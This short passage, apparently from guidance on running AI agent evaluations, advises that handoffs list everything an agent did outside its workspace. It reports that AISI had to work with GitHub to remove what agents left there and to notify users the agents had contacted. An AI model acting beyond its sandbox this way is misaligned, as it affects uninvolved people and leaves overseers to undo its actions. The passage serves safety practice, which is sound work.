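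Whatever stops the run, the handoff should include a list, taken from the harness's logs, of everything the agent did outside its own workspace, because there is often clean-up to do after a run stops. After ending its runs, AISI had to work with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.
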